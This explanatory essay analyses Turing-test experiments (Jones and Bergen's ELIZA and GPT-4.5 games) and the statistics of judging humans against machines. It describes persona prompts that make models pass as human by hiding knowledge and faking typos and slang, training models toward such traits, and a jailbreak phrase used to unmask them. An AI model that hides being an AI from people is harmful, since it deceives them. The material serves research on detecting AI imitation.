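Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which prevents researchers from picking a favourable analysis after seeing the results. They would count a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 percent, provided that ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50 percent.

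The machines tested alongside ELIZA included three language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. Each machine competed against a person, never against another machine. All three models received a basic prompt that told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave them the rules of the game and some recent news. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also tested with a persona prompt, which added instructions about what sort of person to imitate.

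| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with paid workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (107 games) | 76% (147 games) | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% (108 games) | 65% (139 games) | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% (53 games) | 47% (70 games) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (65 games) | 42% (76 games) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% (60 games) | 27% (73 games) | 23% |
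| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (54 games) | 25% (71 games) | 21% |

ELIZA's win rate was well below 50 percent in both groups, so the judges were not all guessing. Both models with a persona passed, and judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in nearly three games out of four. Guessing can't explain that result, because it can only bring a win rate closer to 50 percent.

The students were better than the paid workers at telling each machine from a person. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because the students went to the same university as the human witnesses and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Still, most of them chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student.

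Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 other Prolific workers and conversations that always lasted 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. ELIZA's win rate was 17 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5 and 56 percent for LLaMa, both with the persona. In the five-minute games with paid workers, ELIZA's and LLaMa's win rates had each been about ten points higher. Either drop could be due to chance, and the participants were different people, but the extra time may have helped the judges a little.

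Judges in the five-minute games were less accurate about ELIZA when the games ran longer. This result is harder to interpret because judges could stop early, and those who recognised a machine at once had little reason to continue.

In a much smaller test in Finland, judges gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones in 36 completed games, and were undecided in the other three, according to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder for a language model.

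Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, think that Jones and Bergen's judges should have done better. They point out that about a quarter of judges in the five-minute test failed to identify even ELIZA. They also object that participants took no quiz on the instructions and earned no bonus for a correct answer. These complaints are reasonable and may explain some of ELIZA's wins. Rahimov and colleagues also say that judges became less accurate as they played more games, but Jones and Bergen found the opposite among the paid workers and no clear trend among the students.

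### Why some judges chose ELIZA

Many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human had a reason, so inattention only partly explains their choice. One wrote that "they were sarcastic", and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA's DOCTOR script contains no sarcasm, but it answers questions with questions, which can sound rude to someone who has asked something simple.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, includes several of these games. One judge, who was 100 percent confident that ELIZA was human, described it as a typical confused person who didn't know what to talk about. Another noticed that the real person was trying to help and ELIZA wasn't, and took this as a sign that ELIZA was human, since an AI wouldn't know how to be unhelpful. That judge was only 26 percent confident.

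These judges seem to have been looking for a polite, fluent and helpful assistant, which is what most people now know as AI. ELIZA doesn't resemble one, and in the 2023 test some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model. Jones and Bergen add that ELIZA's cautious replies keep it from making factual mistakes, because it hardly ever states a fact.

Judges at the early Loebner contests quickly recognised ELIZA's technique. The same technique now makes a program somewhat harder to identify, because judges expect machines to behave differently. Corti and Gillespie's results also fit this explanation. Their text judges took part before ChatGPT existed, and none mistook Cleverbot for the human. But these judges had ten minutes and talked to a different bot, so the change in people's idea of AI may not be why they weren't fooled.

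Rudeness didn't always help a witness. In another game that Jones and Bergen print, the judge chose ELIZA as the human with 87 percent confidence because the other witness, who was the real human, seemed too hostile. The judge explained, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile". The judge who took rudeness as evidence of a person had also chosen ELIZA.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to measure the ELIZA effect. But judges who chose it because it was confused or unhelpful mistook it for a person who was bad at conversation. They didn't see understanding in its replies. ELIZA's win rate therefore doesn't measure how many people would credit it with understanding if they knew it was a machine.

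### What the judges asked

Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, whereas Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In 61 percent of the five-minute games in the 2026 paper, judges asked about things like the witness's day or job. In 50 percent they asked about opinions, feelings, experiences or humour. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 percent of games, and tested its awareness of its situation, such as the weather or the game itself, in 13 percent. Only 12 percent of games included a question about knowledge or reasoning. A game could fall into several of these categories.

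Small talk suits a simple bot because there are few wrong answers. It suits a language model for a different reason. Asking about human experiences was one of the judges' least successful approaches, and Jones and Bergen suggest this is because models learn from a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it was told before. Gibberish had also exposed Epstein's Ivana. But few judges tried these methods, and those who did may have been better judges in other ways. An experimenter would have to tell randomly chosen judges to type gibberish to find out how much it helps.

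The best questions also varied between experiments. In the 2024 test, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75 percent of the time, but two years later that approach was among the worst. The models, the format and the number of judges using each approach had all changed.

In the 2026 paper, 27 percent of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts were about the witness's language, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. Another 23 percent were about the flow of the conversation, such as whether a witness kept avoiding questions. Many judges could only report a feeling. Few mentioned knowledge or reasoning, but those who thought a witness was human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate.

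The Loebner judges who suspected Cynthia Clay of being a computer because she knew too much were wrong, but it is now often sensible to suspect a witness for that reason. An able machine therefore has to hide some of its knowledge to pass as human, whereas an examination in Turing's style would reward it for showing that knowledge.

The categories are approximate. GPT-4o sorted the questions and reasons for the five-minute games in 2026. Two people did this in 2024, and they agreed on only about half of the labels for judges' reasons. People also don't always know why they made a choice, and a judge may look for a respectable reason after picking a witness.

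### The same score as ELIZA

GPT-4o without a persona won 27 of 125 games (22%) and ELIZA won 31 of 133 (23%), even though GPT-4o could explain a poem, translate it and write a program to count its syllables, and ELIZA can do none of this. Any real advantage GPT-4o had with these judges was probably less than about nine percentage points.

Without a persona, GPT-4.5 was probably somewhat better than ELIZA at passing for human, but there were too few games in each group to establish it. GPT-4.5 did better by nine points among the students and 15 among the paid workers, and Jones and Bergen report that neither difference was significant. If we combine the groups, GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between it and ELIZA only about three times in 100. Jones and Bergen hadn't planned that calculation, so it is weaker evidence than a registered test.

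The paid workers' verdicts show how little a non-significant result can mean. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games with them. This was not significantly below 50 percent, so by the registered criterion judges couldn't tell it from a person. But it was also not significantly above ELIZA's score, which was clearly below 50 percent. The sample was too small to show whether GPT-4.5 was closer to a person or to ELIZA.

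The gap between GPT-4.5's and ELIZA's results was modest at best, even though GPT-4.5 can do far more. The judges' reasons suggest that ELIZA won some games because it was unlike the AI they knew, while GPT-4o lost because it was that AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI.

GPT-4o's low score did expose a real weakness. Its prompt told it to pass for human, and it failed to work out how. Jones and Bergen remark that even very capable models can't easily infer what will seem human unless someone tells them. But this is a narrow skill, and anyone who read the score as a measure of general ability would have ranked GPT-4o with ELIZA, a program from 1966.

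### What the persona adds

GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36 to 73 percent with the persona. The prompt, which Jones and Bergen print in full, describes a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and doesn't try very hard to seem human. It tells the model to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, use slang such as "fr" and "ngl" in moderation, and keep most replies under five words. The character also lacks wide knowledge of the world and shouldn't pretend to have it.

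Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old so that judges would excuse what the program didn't know. The 19-year-old persona mainly hides how much a model knows. The short replies also give the judge less evidence. In a typical five-minute game, four replies of under five words each would total fewer than 20 words.

Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts with seven models on visitors to their website. In the 2023 test, they had found that models generally did better when told to make more spelling mistakes. One prompt scored 50 percent when it asked for more mistakes and 35 percent when it asked for fewer. So the 73 percent depends partly on what the people who wrote and selected the prompt had learned about judges, just as ELIZA's question about "everybody" depends on what Weizenbaum knew about patients.

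In 2025 Jones and Bergen wrote that whether the credit belongs to the model or to the writers of its prompt is "a distinction without a difference". Every AI system needs some instructions, they argue, and developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They are right if the aim is to find out whether a system can deceive people, because a fraudster can write a prompt too. The distinction matters more if someone uses the score to judge how intelligent the model is.

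In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) have since trained models in roughly this way. They took 557 of Jones and Bergen's games, used a language model to list how the people differed from the machines, and reduced the list to 16 traits. They calculated how strongly each trait predicted that a witness was human. Brief, casual replies were the strongest predictor, followed by small typos and uneven punctuation. The persona prompt had told the models to type much as the real participants did.

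Hasan and colleagues trained seven models of different sizes to score higher on these traits, and found no clear link between a model's size and how much it improved. They then asked 69 people to play a doctor, chat with two models playing a patient, and choose the one that felt more human. A trained model with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, won 62 percent of its comparisons, compared with 54 percent for the untrained version and 34 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. But the trained model scored lowest of the three on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, with 52 to the untrained version's 55 and GPT-4o-mini's 61.

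No real person took part in those comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained model would beat one.

### Can tricks beat a real person?

Jones and Bergen accept that style explains some of their results, but not that it explains all of them. In a three-party test, they argue, a machine has to do more than seem plausibly human. It has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. A model might fail for superficial reasons, such as sounding too formal, but models "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone". (The 2025 version said that the machine must seem more human than each real person, which is too strong, since a machine can lose half of its games and still pass.)

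ELIZA, which relies entirely on tricks, beat a real person in 31 of 133 games. Tricks alone can therefore win some direct comparisons, so anyone defending the test has to argue that they can't win half the time.

Rahimov and colleagues' experiment is a better test of this. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, with and without a prompt telling it to be sarcastic, make occasional typos and change its mind. Judges had to pass a short quiz before talking to the model and a person side by side for five minutes. The judge and the human witness both earned a bonus if the judge was right. The model fooled the judge in two of 29 games (7 percent) without the prompt and nine of 31 (29 percent) with it.

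The prompt probably helped the small model a good deal, but it still scored far below 50 percent and only a little above ELIZA's usual score. This supports Jones and Bergen. A humanlike style doesn't seem to be enough when the model is weak, though the comparison with GPT-4.5 isn't exact, because the prompt was different and these judges had more reason to pay attention.

It is less clear how much ability a model needs. With the best prompt in the 2023 test, GPT-4 scored 50 percent and GPT-3.5 only 14 percent, which suggests the stronger model used the same instructions much better. But GPT-3.5 played only 28 games with that prompt. In the 2024 test, with about 100 games each, GPT-4 scored 54 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 50 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps once a model can stay in character through a short conversation, further ability adds little.

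The argument also depends on the real person being a strong competitor. Jones and Bergen told the human witnesses to convince the judge that they were human, but didn't tell them how. The machine got instructions that had already been tested on other judges. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

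An experiment could separate style from ability by varying both. Some human witnesses would follow the persona prompt, and a programmer would rewrite ELIZA's script in short lower-case replies with a little slang. Judging by MGonz and Jenny18, a livelier script would probably help ELIZA. If the rewritten ELIZA still lost most of its games, Jones and Bergen's argument would be much stronger. If people who followed the prompt started beating GPT-4.5, its 73 percent would look like the result of better coaching.

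Rahimov and colleagues object that a machine should never score above 50 percent in a sound Turing test, since it can't be more human than a human. Jones and Bergen answer this well by pointing out that some people seem more human than others. A witty or typical person might also win 73 percent of games against other people, and nobody would call the test flawed.

Although GPT-4.5 with its persona won 73 percent of its games, software could usually tell the machines from the people. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave the same 557 games to GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical signs of machine-written text. It picked out the human in 89 percent of them, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. Human judges had been right in 69 percent of these games when a language model had no persona and in 40 percent when it had one. The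 judges could see a difference too, but they often drew the wrong conclusion from it. Choosing the witness they rejected would have given the right answer in 73 percent of the games against GPT-4.5 with its persona.

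## How can judges' credulity be separated from a system's ability in the results?

Some judges who picked ELIZA as the human were probably guessing, and so were some who picked GPT-4.5. A short calculation shows that guessing raised ELIZA's score and lowered GPT-4.5's. A similar calculation can remove a judge's general tendency to answer "human" or "AI". Correcting for a mistaken idea that most judges share is much harder.

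### How much of a win rate is guessing?

Suppose that a share g of the judges guess, so half of them pick the machine. The other judges pay attention and pick the machine at some rate a. The machine's win rate w is then

w = g/2 + (1 − g) × a

To work out g, we need a machine for which we already know a. ELIZA is the obvious candidate because attentive judges should hardly ever choose it. If they never do, all of ELIZA's 23 percent comes from guessing, and g is 46 percent.

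GPT-4.5 with its persona won 73 percent of its games. Guessers gave it 23 of those percentage points, so the other 50 came from the 54 percent of judges who were paying attention. Those attentive judges must have picked it 50/54, or 93 percent, of the time. The table repeats this calculation for other machines in the five-minute test and shows the results if only a third of the judges guessed.

| Machine | Observed win rate | Attentive judges' rate if 33% guess | Attentive judges' rate if 46% guess |
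|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 84% | 93% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 59% | 61% |
| A machine exactly as convincing as a person | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LLaMa without persona | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 29% | 24% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 10% | 0% |

Guessing pulls every score towards 50 percent, so it raises the scores of weak machines and lowers those of strong ones. At most 54 percent of GPT-4.5's judges could have been guessing, and that would require every other judge to have picked GPT-4.5 as the human.

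To correct for guessing, one has to subtract ELIZA's 23 percent from a machine's score and then divide by the share of judges who were attentive. The subtraction removes the games that the machine wins from guessers, and the division accounts for the games it loses to them. Even a machine that every attentive judge preferred would lose half of its games with guessers, so it could never score above 77 percent. Without the division, a machine exactly as convincing as a person would get 27 percent instead of the correct 50, and GPT-4.5 would fall from 73 percent to 50, which would wrongly erase its lead over real people.

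The 46 percent is an upper bound on the share of judges who were guessing, because some judges chose ELIZA while paying attention. They wrote that it was sarcastic, or too rude for an AI. If attentive judges chose ELIZA in 10 percent of games, guessing by about a third of the judges would be enough to explain its win rate. If they chose it in 23 percent, no guessing would be needed. The bound is also rough because ELIZA played only 133 games. Its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 31 percent, which would put the upper bound between 34 and 62 percent.

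The calculation also assumes that the same share of judges guessed with every machine. That is reasonable for judges who made no effort, since each of them met several machines. But attentive judges also have to guess when they see no difference between two witnesses, and this should happen more often with a good imitator than with ELIZA. If so, the figures for GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would need a larger correction than ELIZA's score suggests.

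Judges' confidence offers another check. In the 2024 two-party test, judges who called GPT-4 human were 73 percent confident on average, which Jones and Bergen take as a sign that they weren't answering at random. But people can be confident for no good reason. The later three-party test labelled the bottom of its confidence scale as a total guess. Jones and Bergen have published their data, so anyone could recalculate the win rates without the verdicts near the bottom of the scale.

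### Separating sensitivity from bias

In a two-party test, a judge can also lean towards one answer, so a machine's score depends on how suspicious its judges are as well as how convincing it is. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

The theory assumes that each conversation gives the judge an impression of how machine-like the witness is. These impressions follow one bell curve for people and another for the machine. The judge answers "AI" when the impression passes a threshold. A suspicious judge has a low threshold, so catches more machines but also mistakes more people for machines. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

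The calculation uses the hit rate H, which is the share of machines that judges call machines, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of people that judges call machines.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that judges can't tell the two kinds of witness apart.

In the 2024 test, judges called real people human 67 percent of the time, so F was 33 percent. They called GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time, so H was 46 percent.

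d′ for GPT-4 = z(0.46) − z(0.33) = −0.10 + 0.44 = 0.34

For ELIZA, which judges called human 22 percent of the time, H was 78 percent.

d′ for ELIZA = z(0.78) − z(0.33) = 0.77 + 0.44 = 1.21

Judges could therefore tell ELIZA from people fairly well, but GPT-4 only slightly. With about 100 games for each kind of witness, the figure for GPT-4 could easily be wrong by 0.3 in either direction.

If the same conversations had gone to more trusting judges, whose threshold was 0.4 standard deviations higher, GPT-4's score would have risen from 54 to 69 percent, ELIZA's from 22 to 35, and the human witnesses' from 67 to 80. But d′ would have stayed at 0.34 for GPT-4 and 1.21 for ELIZA. This correction depends on the human witnesses' scores. ELIZA's score can't replace them, because 35 percent might mean either that judges were trusting or that they were bad at recognising ELIZA.

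Response bias has its own measure, the criterion c:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c is a lean towards "human", with H and F defined as above. It is 0.27 for GPT-4 and people, and −0.17 for ELIZA and people, which is a lean towards "AI". The judges hadn't changed their habits, since they didn't know which witness they would get. The value changes because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint depends on the machine. Judges called a third of real people machines, and the threshold that produced this rate looks suspicious in a comparison with ELIZA but generous in one with GPT-4.

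Warnings should mainly affect c, the measure of bias. Levine's warned participants caught more lies but disbelieved more truths, as a lower threshold for calling something a lie would produce. Telling judges different things about how common machines are would test the theory itself in the same way. *Represented but misread* (2026) sets up this test for language models acting as judges, with prompts that put the share of AI texts at 20, 50 or 80 percent. By Bayes's rule, going from 20 to 80 percent should multiply the odds that a text is AI-written by 16, whatever the text. That should change the judges' bias but not their sensitivity.

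Yan and colleagues had participants chat in groups without knowing that some members were machines. They report a d′ of 0.12, with a 95 percent interval from just below 0 to 0.26, and found no sign of a skilled minority when they calculated d′ for each participant. They describe the lean towards "human" as slight because β, another measure of bias, was 1.065, where 1 means no bias. But β is always close to 1 when d′ is close to 0, however strongly judges lean. The same data give a c of about 0.54, or 0.38 without the "not sure" answers, which is a substantial lean.

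Guessing by judges lowers d′, and signal detection doesn't correct for it. If 40 percent of the judges in the 2024 test had tossed a coin, the attentive ones would have had a d′ of about 0.62 for GPT-4, instead of the 0.34 calculated for all judges together. The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. That is doubtful for ELIZA, whose conversations probably resemble one another more than people's do.

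### Why comparing two witnesses removes the lean

In a three-party test, a judge who finds everybody human still has to call one of the two witnesses the machine. The judge's credulity makes both witnesses seem more human by the same amount, so it cancels out when the judge compares them. A judge might still prefer the witness on the left of the screen, but the organiser can deal with that by varying which side the machine appears on.

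The formula for d′ changes slightly:

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

The judge now compares two impressions, both of which vary. The average gap between them is still d′, but the gap's spread is √2 times that of a single impression. ELIZA's judges were right in 77 percent of the five-minute games, which gives a d′ of 1.04. With their personas, LLaMa has a d′ of −0.21 and GPT-4.5 has a d′ of −0.87. A negative d′ means that judges noticed a difference but tended to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

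We can also use d′ to convert results between the two kinds of test. ELIZA's d′ of 1.21 in the two-party test predicts a win rate of about 20 percent in a three-party test, and it won 23 percent about a year later with different judges. GPT-4's d′ of 0.34 predicts about 40 percent, so its 54 percent in the two-party test was a weaker result than 50 percent in a three-party test would have been.

A forced choice stops a lean towards "real" from affecting judges' answers, but an experiment with pictures of faces shows that they can still do worse than chance. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) first showed people one face at a time and asked whether it was real. Ordinary participants recognised only about 30 percent of the artificial faces. They leaned clearly towards "real", with c between 0.34 and 0.38,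 but their d′ was also negative, at about −0.5. Other participants then saw a real and an artificial face side by side and had to say which was not real. Their d′ was still about −0.3, and they were right 42 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### When "no significant difference" isn't evidence

LLaMa without a persona won 33 of its 70 games with the paid workers, or 47 percent. This is not significantly below 50 percent, and Jones and Bergen call the win rate indistinguishable from a person's. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 59 percent, so the true rate could also be 38 percent, which would mean that judges correctly pick the person 62 percent of the time.

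A criterion of "not significantly below 50 percent" is easier to meet in a small experiment. A machine that won two games out of ten would meet it, because a fair coin gives two heads or fewer in ten tosses slightly more than 5 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen guard against this by checking that ELIZA scores significantly below 50 percent, which it probably wouldn't in ten games. But the check shows only that the experiment can detect a machine as poor as ELIZA. With 70 games, a machine whose true win rate was 40 percent would still pass about half the time.

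To show that a difference is small, we first have to decide how small it must be. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. Suppose we decide that a win rate within ten points of 50 percent is close enough. One test checks whether the data rule out a true rate of 40 percent or less, and the other checks whether they rule out 60 percent or more. If the data rule out both, the machine counts as equivalent to a person within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between 40 and 60 percent.

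For LLaMa's 33 wins in 70 games, the 90 percent interval runs from 38 to 57 percent, which extends past the lower equivalence margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) calls such a result undetermined, because the data show neither a difference nor the absence of one large enough to matter. More games might have settled the question, and a narrower margin would require even more.

None of the win rates in the 2026 paper passes this test with a ten-point margin. The test is harsh on GPT-4.5, which fails because its win rate is too high. The first test, against 40 percent, is enough to check whether a machine is at least nearly as convincing as a person. All the results with a persona pass that test except LLaMa's with the students, because 49 wins in 108 games are compatible with a true rate of 38 percent. All the results without a persona fail.

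Whether it is right to drop the second test depends on what the Turing test is for. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) emphasises that Turing's game tests whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person, not whether judges misidentify it. On that view, a 73 percent win rate is a failure, because winning that often distinguishes the machine from a person. But some real people would fail for the same reason, since people differ in how human they seem. For anyone worried about deception, a 73 percent win rate is worse than 50 percent.

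Some AI researchers already use equivalence tests. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines whether smaller versions of models work as well as the originals, commits in advance not to "interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence". *TextSeal* (2026) tests a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in a model's text, by asking people whether they prefer answers with or without it. They showed no significant preference overall. The paper then tested for equivalence within five percentage points, which held in four languages but narrowly failed in Arabic, where the interval reached 5.2 points.

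*BEAGLE* (2026) combines equivalence testing with signal detection to evaluate BEAGLE, a system that imitates students learning to program. In the study, 71 people watched recordings of code being written and said whether each came from a real student. They were right in 450 of 852 cases, or 52.8 percent, and leaned towards answering "real". Their d′ was 0.15, and the researchers conclude that BEAGLE's work is equivalent to students' within a margin of 0.3.

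The procedure is sound, but the test passed only narrowly. The 90 percent interval for d′ runs from about 0 to 0.29, so the test would have failed with a margin of 0.25. A d′ of 0.3 means that an unbiased judge would be right 56 percent of the time, which isn't obviously negligible. The calculation also seems to treat the 852 verdicts as independent, although each person gave about 12.

Any margin can be disputed in this way. Tomek and colleagues give the example of drug regulation, where regulators count a generic drug as equivalent if the 90 percent interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Human-judged tests of AI have no such convention, so researchers must choose and defend a margin, preferably before they see the results.

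### Mistakes that the judges share

Signal detection theory starts from the judge's impression. If people think typing errors are a sign of a human, a machine that makes them will seem more human to nearly everyone, and the whole bell curve of judges' impressions of it will move. This shift changes d′, so d′ can't be used to distinguish a machine that behaves more like a person from one that fits a popular misconception about people.

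Using more judges doesn't help, because averaging removes errors that differ from judge to judge but makes a shared error more certain. Gray and colleagues' ordinary participants judged pairs of faces correctly 42 percent of the time on average. If 101 judges each had that chance of being right about any pair and voted independently, the majority would be right only about 5 percent of the time.

Subtracting ELIZA's score from another system's, or dividing by it, can't correct for an error judges share, because the same belief may help one machine and harm another. Judges' expectation that an AI will be polite and fluent helped ELIZA, which is neither, and probably hurt GPT-4o.

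Researchers can at least check whether the judges missed something. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why judges might fail to recognise a machine. Its text may not differ from a person's, in which case no judge could succeed, or it may differ in ways the judges overlook or misread.

They tested this with short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. People and language models explained what a character in each story was thinking, and the researchers kept only correct explanations, so judges couldn't find the machine by looking for mistakes. Each of 3,824 judges then saw one pair of answers. A simple statistical model that used 12 features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, identified the source 98 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 93 percent for GPT-5. The human judges' d′ was between 1.10 and 1.36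 for GPT-4, but only between 0.27 and 0.77 for GPT-5. (Zhao and colleagues leave out the usual adjustment for a forced choice. On the scale used above for ELIZA, these figures would be about 0.8 to 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.5.)

GPT-5's answers were a little more like people's than GPT-4's were, but the judges' performance fell much more than the statistical model's. Part of the reason seems to be that judges kept giving weight to length, which had been a good sign of AI when GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, and punctuation and typing errors had become better clues, but judges made little use of them.

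The wording of the question also affected the results. Half of the judges had to find the AI's answer and half had to find the human's, which is the same task because identifying one also identifies the other. Yet with GPT-5, d′ was 0.77 for judges looking for the AI and 0.27 for those looking for the human. A forced choice removes judges' bias towards one answer, but evidently not the effect of what they are told to look for.

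This method shows that the judges could have done better, but it doesn't measure what the machine can do. A program that recognises GPT-5 by its punctuation, for example, has found a real difference that has nothing to do with understanding stories.

Shared errors can also disappear when the machine changes. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces from a newer kind of image generator and a more varied set of people. Participants judged the real faces to be real more often than the artificial ones. Reversing every verdict would therefore have made these results worse, although it would have improved the results with Gray and colleagues' faces.

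## Do experts, trained judges or AI judges do better?

Most judges in these tests were students, paid volunteers or website visitors. If credulity is a weakness of ordinary people, an organiser could reduce its effect by choosing better judges.

Two cases in which bots fooled experts don't show how an expert would do in a fair test. Epstein had directed a Turing test and still wrote to the chatbot Ivana for months, but he wasn't acting as a judge. The psychiatrists who read PARRY's transcripts did no better than guessing, but they couldn't ask any questions.

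### Judges who know about AI

Jones and Bergen asked their participants afterwards about their age, how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. None of these predicted accuracy consistently across the students and the paid workers, and none predicted it in the 15-minute games. Among the paid workers, accuracy varied with gender, the number of games played and how intelligent they thought AI was, but none of this held among the students. When researchers check many traits in two groups, a few such results will turn up by chance.

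This is fair evidence that people who use chatbots a lot are not, as a group, much better judges, though it doesn't rule out a few exceptional ones. Each participant judged only four games, and one in 16 people would get all four right by guessing, so a perfect score is weak evidence of skill. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology to find out whether anybody can reliably tell humans from machines.

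In other experiments knowledge did help, but only with part of the task. Zhao and colleagues showed judges pairs of written answers and asked them how often they used chatbots. Chatbot use made no difference when the machine was GPT-4. With GPT-5, frequent users did better when asked to find the AI's answer, but not when asked to find the human's. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues report something similar in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). In their 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, 33 AI experts recognised more of the machines' answers than other judges did but were no better at recognising people's.

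Experts who catch more machines without accusing more people are better at telling the two apart. But with only 33 experts, the lack of a significant difference in how they judged people is weak evidence that they didn't accuse more of them. They may have accused somewhat more, in which case part of the gain would come from greater suspicion.

Knowledge of the particular machine may help a judge more than general knowledge of AI. *Cultural Competence in Context*, which describes the Turing test in Finland, attributes the model's success to judges underestimating what a language model could do in Finnish. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for English emails might make the same mistake. The paper's explanation is an interpretation of 36 games, though, and the researchers didn't vary how much the judges knew.

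### Five readers who were almost never wrong

The best results for human judges come from people who read articles rather than held conversations. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, paid freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. Language models wrote the other half, using the title and subtitle of a real article for each.

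Four of the readers rarely or never used language models for writing. On the first 60 articles, they correctly identified 57 percent of the AI-written ones but also labeled 52 percent of the human-written ones as AI, which gives a d′ of only about 0.13. Their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5. Five other readers regularly used language models for jobs such as editing and copywriting. They identified 93 percent of the AI-written articles and mislabeled 4 percent of the human-written ones, a d′ of about 3.2. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

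Russell and colleagues gave the readers no training or feedback. When one of their first five readers proved nearly perfect, they recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who were about as good. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't separate the effect of using language models from the effect of working with text, since people who edit for a living may read more closely.

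The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI and correct grammar as a sign of a human. The experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed that journalists repeat "says", while a model varies it with "notes" and "explains".

This knowledge didn't always carry over to a new model. One expert, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Anthropic's Claude, caught 80 percent of the articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also mistook 30 percent of the human articles in the same batch for AI writing. Another expert, who put too much trust in informal writing as a sign of a human author, caught only 17 percent of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none once the model was instructed to write more like a human. Neither lapse showed in the majority vote because the other experts made up for them.

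It is hard to say how these five would do in a Turing test. An article gives the reader hundreds of words of polished prose, whereas the persona prompt asked for replies of a few words, which leave hardly any room for words like "testament". But a judge in a conversation can ask questions, which the readers could not do. Russell and colleagues make no claim about how well their experts would judge anything other than such articles.

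### People mistaken for machines

Judges can also be too suspicious and mistake a human for a machine. Contest organisers call the hidden humans "confederates", and this mistake is called the "confederate effect". In 1991, three judges took Cynthia Clay for a machine because of her knowledge of Shakespeare. At the 2003 Loebner contest, at the University of Surrey, two judges rated the female confederate "definitely a machine" and two gave the male confederate the same rating, including one judge who gave it to both.

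Judges often mistake people for machines outside contests too. In Jones and Bergen's two-party tests, judges took about a third of the real people for machines. When Zhang and colleagues showed judges conversations between two people, the judges called them human only 64 percent of the time.

More suspicion would make judges mistake people for machines more often without making them more accurate overall. In the 2024 two-party test, judges caught 46 of every 100 GPT-4 witnesses and recognised 67 of every 100 people, which makes 113 correct verdicts out of 200. If their threshold for calling a witness a machine had been 0.6 standard deviations lower, but they had been no better at telling the two apart, they would have caught 69 machines and recognised 44 people, which also makes 113 correct verdicts.

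General suspicion can't help a judge in a three-party test. Russell's experts caught more machines than the other readers and mistook fewer people for machines, so they must have been reading the evidence better rather than just being more suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues also told some judges that half of the responses came from people, but this didn't change the results significantly. Perhaps judges already assumed this, since without the information they called 53 or 54 percent of the machines' answers human in the language tasks.

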